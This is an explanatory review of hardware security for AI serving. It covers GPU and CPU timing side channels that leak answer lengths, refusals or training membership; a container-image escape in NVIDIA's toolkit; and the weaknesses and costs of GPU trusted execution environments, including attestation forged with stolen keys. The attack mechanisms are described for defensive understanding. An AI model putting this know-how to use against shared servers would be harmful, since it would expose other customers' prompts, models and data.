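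*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that GPUs can leak information without such a connection. Each GPU uses the server's main memory through a memory controller, a circuit that handles reads and writes. If two GPUs share a controller, heavy activity by one delays the other. To detect these delays, the attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in main memory and times each read.

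The delay depends more on how many different pages the victim uses than on how much data it moves, probably because the IOMMU has only a small cache of recent translations. When the victim writes to many pages, the cache runs out of room and the IOMMU has to look up translations in main memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads.

In one test, the victim wrote 4 GB per second, either to a small area of memory that it kept reusing or across a large one. The attacker's reads stayed close to their normal speed with the small area, but each took about 80 nanoseconds longer with the large one. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers switched off the IOMMU and returned when they switched it back on. Switching it off would still be a bad defence, because the IOMMU limits what a hijacked GPU can reach.

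Two cooperating programs could use this channel to send data slowly but reliably:

| Speed | Errors |
|---|---|
| 20 bits per second | 0 to 2% |
| 50 bits per second | 0.5% |
| 100 bits per second | About 9% |

At 20 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 13 seconds. Higher speeds leave too few measurements per bit, because the sender's activity also slows the receiver's reads.

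Spying on a victim that doesn't cooperate is harder. Song and colleagues targeted language models that kept part of their data in main memory to save space on the GPU. Longer answers caused longer delays, which let the attacker rank the answers by length. The ranking's correlation with the true lengths was 0.99 when the researchers fixed the lengths, but fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model ended its answers on its own.

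The attacker could also sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request. This worked with 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for refusals and answers) on a small Qwen2.5 model, whose refusals were short. The attack failed on Mistral-7B, which usually answered forbidden questions at full length.

Noise is the main limit. In one test on a real model, the delay was only about 6 nanoseconds on an 872-nanosecond read, while the normal read time can drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute. The attacker has to find where each answer starts and ends in this signal, but succeeded in only six of nine runs on the three larger models. Requests also had to be about two seconds apart, because closer ones merged into a single signal.

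The attack also works only if the victim writes to main memory steadily. Song and colleagues tested vLLM and LMCache, widely used programs for serving language models, in four configurations. The attacker did no better than guessing, probably because this software writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds. A busy commercial chatbot is therefore a poor target. The risk is greater for someone who runs a model too large for the rented GPU to save money.

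### Detecting when Intel's matrix unit wakes up

Servers can also run AI models on the CPU. Since the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable processors, each core has had its own matrix multiplication accelerator, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that AMX powers down in stages when idle. Powering it back up can add up to 20,000 clock cycles to an instruction, or about 7 microseconds at 3 GHz. A program can therefore time an AMX instruction to determine how recently another program on the same core used AMX.

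Timing AMX instructions can reveal whether a particular input was in a model's training data. The attack works on "early-exit" networks, which save time by skipping their remaining layers once their confidence in an answer is high enough. For example, a 12-layer network might be able to stop after layer 4. It is more likely to stop early on inputs from its training data, because its confidence tends to be higher on those. AMX then sits idle for longer, which makes the attacker's next AMX instruction slower.

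The attack was 81% accurate on an early-exit version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It recognised 78% of the training examples and correctly rejected 84% of the others. An attack on an early-exit version of the convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, was 99.72% accurate. Another attack targeted a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each input to only some of its parts. It identified, without error, which part had handled an input. This attack relies on the parts doing different amounts of work.

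An accuracy of 81% is less useful when few of the tested inputs were in the training data. If an attacker tests 1,000 documents and 10 were used in training, the attack should flag about 8 of those 10 but also about 158 of the other 990. A flag could support a suspicion that a document was used in training but couldn't prove it.

The attacker's program must run on the same core as the model, and the model must use AMX and do more work for some inputs than for others. A network that always runs every layer doesn't reveal its confidence this way. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for the most serious versions of the leak. Kalyanapu and colleagues think the most practical fix is to power AMX off whenever the core switches programs, which raises power consumption by 2 to 12%.

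### A container image that takes over the server

A container normally can't use the server's GPU until software on the server connects them. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit does this. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a container image take control of the server. An image is the package of files and settings from which a container starts, and many AI services let customers supply their own.

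When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full rights on the server. The helper inherited settings from the container's image, including ones that affect how a program loads its code. This made the toolkit a confused deputy, because a malicious image could make the helper load the attacker's code and run it with those rights. The attacker didn't need to corrupt memory or guess an address.

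With control of the server, the attacker could read, change or steal the data and models of every customer on it. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10. It affected all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, although only one mode was vulnerable in the oldest ones. Wiz says the flaw put thousands of organisations at risk. Briefly's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* says it affected 37% of cloud environments, but Wiz's report doesn't contain this figure.

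Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, and operators who couldn't update immediately could switch off the vulnerable helper. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a July 2025 assessment in which the US agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

Wiz had found another serious flaw in the toolkit in 2024, CVE-2024-0132, that also allowed a full takeover. A third, CVE-2026-24260, became public on 1 July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives its severity as 8.5. The toolkit checked something and used it later, so an attacker could change it in between. Samsung's NPU software had the same kind of mistake. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded no known exploitation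 on the day of publication.

Containers share an operating-system kernel, so even a perfect toolkit would not make them a strong barrier. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, and describes one that an AI system found in code human researchers had mostly ignored. LWN's *NGINX2Root* describes another case from 2026, in which researchers broke into a web server inside a container and then used a kernel flaw to take over the whole machine.

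### Which defences work against which attacks

The attacks cross different boundaries, so a separate server is the only single measure that stops them all. The table shows whether each defence protects one customer from another.

| Defence | Container toolkit flaws | Memory barriers between MIG partitions | Timing between GPUs through main memory | AMX timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing patches | Yes | No | No | Partly |
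| A virtual machine around each customer's containers | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| A whole GPU for each customer | No | Yes | No | No |
| A separate memory controller for each customer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Separate CPU cores for each customer | No | No | No | Yes |
| A whole server for each customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**A virtual machine around each customer's containers** gives the customer a separate operating system. If the toolkit runs inside the virtual machine, a malicious image that escapes its container controls only that machine. To reach other customers, the attacker would need a second flaw in the virtualisation software. Wiz recommends at least one such strong barrier. Virtual machines probably don't prevent timing attacks, because they still share the same hardware. Song and colleagues tested their attack across containers and user accounts but not virtual machines,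 so the "probably not" in the table is an inference.

**Giving each customer a whole GPU** also prevents one customer from using Rowhammer to corrupt another's data on the GPU. It wastes capacity when the model is small, and customers whose containers share an operating system are still exposed to the most damaging attack in this group.

**Partitioning shared resources** protects only the resources that are partitioned. MIG divides the L2 cache's storage but does not isolate the effects of barriers. Separate memory controllers are more effective against the attack between GPUs. In one test, a victim on the attacker's controller delayed reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on another controller. This defense requires a server with several controllers and an operator who knows which controller each GPU uses.

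If separation isn't possible, the victim can hide its activity by constantly using the same large amount of memory. With 256 MB of this padding, even an attacker who adapted to the defence could only guess. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the padding would slow a real service.

For most customers, a whole GPU inside a virtual machine seems a sensible choice. Timing attacks are still possible, but they mostly reveal lengths and activity, whereas a container escape exposes everything. Customers who consider even lengths and activity sensitive, or who fear that a malicious program already inside the system will send out a key, have good reason to pay for a whole server.

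Patching is essential for the toolkit because its flaws are programming mistakes. The helper program never needed the image's dangerous settings, so NVIDIA could stop it from using them without slowing the GPU or making it less useful. Once an operator installs the new version, an attack with the same image fails.

The timing channels come from hardware features working as designed. Barriers keep calculations correct, a shared memory controller saves money, and powering down AMX saves electricity. An update can reduce some of these leaks, but usually by giving up part of the benefit. The AMX fix, for example, increases power consumption. The barrier attack might be easier to weaken, since Ampere GPUs can launch kernels without triggering barriers, but Hopper may use them at launch for a reason NVIDIA has not published. Even if NVIDIA removed them from kernel launches, two cooperating programs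 could still issue barriers directly, and stopping that would probably require a change to the chip.

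## Encrypting and isolating work on the accelerator

A customer who rents a whole server still has to trust the company that runs it. That company controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and the hypervisor can normally read prompts and model weights in memory. On a phone, an attacker who has taken over the operating system can normally read them too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep out both the server company and this attacker, which makes it the most ambitious defence for accelerators and also the hardest to check.

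### How NVIDIA extends the protected area to the GPU

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial TEE for GPUs with its Hopper generation. It can't work alone, because the customer's programs and data start out on the CPU, in a confidential virtual machine that uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU gives each of these machines its own key, which the hypervisor never gets, and encrypts what the machine writes to its private memory.

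NVIDIA has published little about how the GPU's side works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by studying NVIDIA's patents and monitoring the driver of an H100, a Hopper data-centre GPU.

When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. The driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then establishes a shared secret with the GPU, and the two derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also closes the window through which the host can normally read GPU registers and memory. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions in this window, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned a value, and no public documentation explains what each of them does.

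The next step is attestation, a signed proof of the hardware and software that are running. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs a report containing 64 measurements, or fingerprints, of the GPU's firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them. It then compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of correct values. If any fingerprint doesn't match, the customer should not send any data. The CPU produces a similar report about the virtual machine.

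The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts each prompt and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary main memory that both can access. The GPU fetches the prompt by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. GPU kernels then work on the decrypted data. The GPU encrypts the answer and returns it the same way. Each message uses a new counter value, so an attacker can't replay an old one. Existing CUDA programs need no changes.

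### What is encrypted and what is only closed off

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| The link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Probably access control only |

Sources disagree about the last entry. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory on both generations, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell encrypts this memory, but its researchers had no protected Blackwell GPU to test. It is safer to assume that anyone who gets past the access control can read the weights. Tapping the memory directly would be difficult, since the chips are in the same package as the GPU and opening it would probably destroy them.

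The link between CPU and GPU is also only partly protected. The driver and the GPU's management processor exchange commands through a queue in shared memory, the channel that GPUBreach abused. In protected mode, they encrypt the contents of each command but leave the queue's bookkeeping data readable. An attacker who controls the host can see when commands arrive, and could change the bookkeeping data to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip some of them. The signals that report when the GPU has finished wiping memory are also unprotected.

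Gu and colleagues reported these gaps to NVIDIA and didn't use them to steal a prompt or a model. But they couldn't confirm how CUDA protects the customer's data, because that part of the software is closed-source.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they presumably prefer low overhead figures, but they also report high ones.

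| Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | 1 | Usually about 1%, at most 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| Training two models | 8 | 11 to 13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

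The calculations themselves hardly slow down, because the GPU does them on decrypted data. The cost comes from moving data and commands across a protected boundary. Launching a GPU kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command now goes through an encrypted channel. In one test, a model needed about 185 launches for each step, in which it writes one token for every user it is serving:

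185 × 12.25 microseconds = about 2.27 milliseconds

The launches alone made the step about 50% longer than the 4.51 milliseconds it took without protection. This added time is the same however much work each kernel does, so it matters less when the model serves many users at once. CUDA can also record a series of GPU kernels as a "graph" and launch them all with one command. In a test program with 181 launches per step, this reduced the protected version's running time from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

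The slowdown of 34 to 39% comes instead from a delay between steps. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens to the CPU. Normally it starts the next step during this copy, but with protection on, the standard software waits for the copy to finish. At the highest load tested, the GPU was busy 57% of the time with protection on, compared with 74% with it off.

The patch moves the waiting to a separate CPU thread. Asad and Grunseid report that it cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. The table alone doesn't show how much the patch helps, because the patched test used a much larger model, whose longer steps hide fixed delays better.

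Encryption reduces the speed of NVLink between GPUs by 10 to 18%. This matters most while a language model reads the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. A long answer spreads that delay over more tokens, which is why the short answers in the table had the largest slowdowns. During training, the GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout. On Hopper, which can't encrypt NVLink, protected GPUs have to send data to each other through the host, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

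The link to the CPU slows down even more. Only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, which limits the link to about 10 GB per second in most of the tests, compared with about 52 GB per second without protection. Loading a 100 GB model therefore takes at least 10 seconds instead of 2. The delay is minor if the model then stays on the GPU, but if its weights had to be fetched repeatedly from main memory, every fetch would be slower.

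These results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to reject the protection for ordinary chatbot use if the operator has the right software. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take.

### Forging the CPU's signature

*TEE.fail*, an attack published in October 2025, showed how much the GPU depends on the CPU. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device called an interposer between the CPU and its memory, where it records the traffic (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

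The CPU encrypts this traffic, but according to CyberInsider the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same value at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a program writes each bit of a four-bit key to one address, and the attacker records A7, 3C, 3C and A7. The attacker doesn't know which code stands for 0, but the key must be either 0110 or 1001. Real cryptographic programs are more complicated, but the researchers still extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

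An attacker who has an attestation key can sign false reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The post says this takes about 15 minutes.

The GPU's report proves that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode, but only the CPU's report proves that the driver is inside a confidential virtual machine. A dishonest operator with a stolen key can run the driver in an ordinary virtual machine and forge the CPU's report. The customer's checks succeed, and the customer sends prompts and weights to a machine whose memory the operator can read. That memory also holds the keys for the GPU's encrypted traffic, so the attack works without breaking the GPU's own encryption.

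Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks also rely on the CPU's TEE, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models from the most capable states.

According to the forum post, Intel and AMD both say their TEEs aren't designed to stop interposer attacks. The post adds that a microcode update can't fix Intel's memory encryption and that AMD plans no firmware updates. NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who taps the link between CPU and GPU, but excludes one who opens the chip package. None of these TEEs guarantees availability, since the operator can always switch the machine off.

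Excluding interposers from the threat model is hard to reconcile with the purpose of confidential computing, which is to protect the customer's data from an operator who owns the server and can open it. In a large, guarded data centre, an employee would still find it hard to install an interposer unnoticed. If the server belongs to a small or anonymous provider, attestation alone is now weak evidence that the data is safe.

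Some attacks on confidential virtual machines don't require opening the server. Gu and colleagues list several, including TELESCOPE, a 2026 attack that leaks data from TDX through the performance counters of a neighbouring CPU core. Intel and AMD can reduce such flaws with firmware and microcode updates, so customers should check that the server's attestation report shows a recent version.

Future systems may let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without the staging buffer. Linux 6.19 added the first support for the necessary link encryption and device checks in February 2026. Direct access should make transfers faster, but customers will still have to trust the CPU. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the CPU. Its accelerator controls access to its own memory and verifies the order of its tasks. Thiergart and colleagues call this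 approach promising but warn that such hardware features take years to develop.

### Switching an NPU between open and protected modes

Many phones already have a TEE called TrustZone, which divides an Arm processor into a normal world for apps and the operating system, and a secure world for jobs such as storing keys. TrustZone suits small jobs better than language models because it can protect only a few areas of memory, and each must be one continuous block. On a test board with half of its 16 GB of memory in use, setting aside an 8 GB block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory.

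Phones also leave the NPU in the normal world because moving its driver back and forth is complicated. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the calculations for a 128-token prompt took about 30 seconds without the NPU, instead of 2.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems by letting the operating system manage memory that it can't read. A small program called a monitor runs beneath the operating system and controls a second set of page tables, which every memory access from the normal world must pass through. When the secure world needs a page, the monitor removes that page's entry from the tables. The operating system can still request the page back, but the secure world erases it before returning it.

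The monitor protects the NPU in a similar way. It removes the operating system's access to the NPU's control registers and isolates the NPU driver. It also configures the SMMU so that the NPU can reach only protected pages. A hijacked operating system therefore can't use the NPU as a confused deputy to copy the weights into ordinary memory. When the job finishes, the monitor returns the NPU to the operating system.

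| What was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Switching the NPU between modes | 0.21 milliseconds |
| Getting 8 GB of protected memory | 0.57 seconds |
| Writing tokens, compared with no protection | 3% slower on average, 6.3% at worst |
| Ordinary programs while protection is on | 2.5% slower on average |

Wu and colleagues built a working prototype on a NanoPC-T6 development board rather than a phone. They couldn't modify the NPU's closed-source software, so they used a community project that had reverse-engineered it.

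FlexServe protects the model's owner better than its user. If an ordinary app sends the prompt, a hijacked operating system can read the prompt before it enters the secure world and the answer after it leaves. Full privacy requires the app to run in the secure world too. The weights are unencrypted in main memory while the model runs, so FlexServe doesn't stop someone who taps the memory chips from reading them.

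### Decrypting weights on the way into the chip

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) also proposes a defence against that attacker. To show the danger of shared memory, Naskar read the weights of three small models from the main memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier and recovered every byte. The attack required root rights but no software flaw.

Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in main memory, and a circuit on the chip decrypts them as they stream into the NPU's internal memory. Decrypting data only after it arrives would delay every read. Tessera avoids most of this delay by computing a keystream, a series of random-looking bits, from a secret key and the data's address. The address is available as soon as the NPU requests the data, so the circuit can compute the keystream while the memory is still responding. When the encrypted weights arrive, one XOR with the keystream decrypts them.

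On three processors, preparing the keystream for 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while reading from memory took 39 to 72. Only the XOR adds a delay, of about 2 clock cycles for every 128 cycles of data:

128 ÷ 130 = 98.5% of the normal speed

This is a calculation, and nobody has built the chip. The keystream times come from software running on ordinary CPUs, and the model leaves out details such as competition for memory. Naskar also says that encrypting memory in whole pages could require up to 32 times as much data traffic. That comparison seems unfair to the memory encryption Intel and AMD already use, which encrypts and decrypts data as it passes through the memory controller and doesn't need to fetch a whole page.

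The design also has gaps. The developer encrypts the weights before distributing them, but the keystream depends on where the weights are stored in the device's memory, and the paper doesn't explain how the developer would know that location in advance. Tessera also can't detect changes to the weights. With XOR, flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, so an attacker who can write to memory or use Rowhammer could ruin a model undetected. Naskar considers this the most urgent problem to fix.

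The usual remedy is to store each block of data with a check code computed with a secret key, but reading these codes takes time. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, reduce the extra reads by matching the size of the checked blocks to the way a neural network uses its data. They tested their design only in simulation, where it was 12.3% faster than earlier protected designs.

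### What a TEE leaves visible

A TEE is meant to keep data secret, but it doesn't hide when the chip is working or for how long. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the time some transfers took revealed their approximate size. They recommend making such transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. NVIDIA already switches off precise GPU timers and detailed profiling in protected mode, but the operator can still watch the traffic from outside. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists such leaks during text generation as an unsolved problem. The timing of kernel launches, which revealed answer lengths across MIG partitions, might leak in the same way.

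Encryption also doesn't hide which addresses a program uses, so someone recording the memory traffic could recognise tokens by the table rows the model reads, much as SLAC did through the cache. Some research designs try to prevent such leaks. Oblivious ML, from 2016, disguises the behaviour of a neural network running inside a CPU's TEE, and Naskar suggests shaping the NPU's memory traffic so that it doesn't reveal a network's layer sizes.

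Power use and electromagnetic emissions are even harder to hide, and FlexServe, Tessera and the design by Xuan and colleagues leave them out of scope. Naskar suggests masking the decryption circuit, which would help protect the key. But the NPU still multiplies the decrypted weights, so a probe over its arithmetic circuits could pick up the same signals as on an unprotected chip. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks and tamper protection for the most valuable models, which is practical in an AI company's own data centre.
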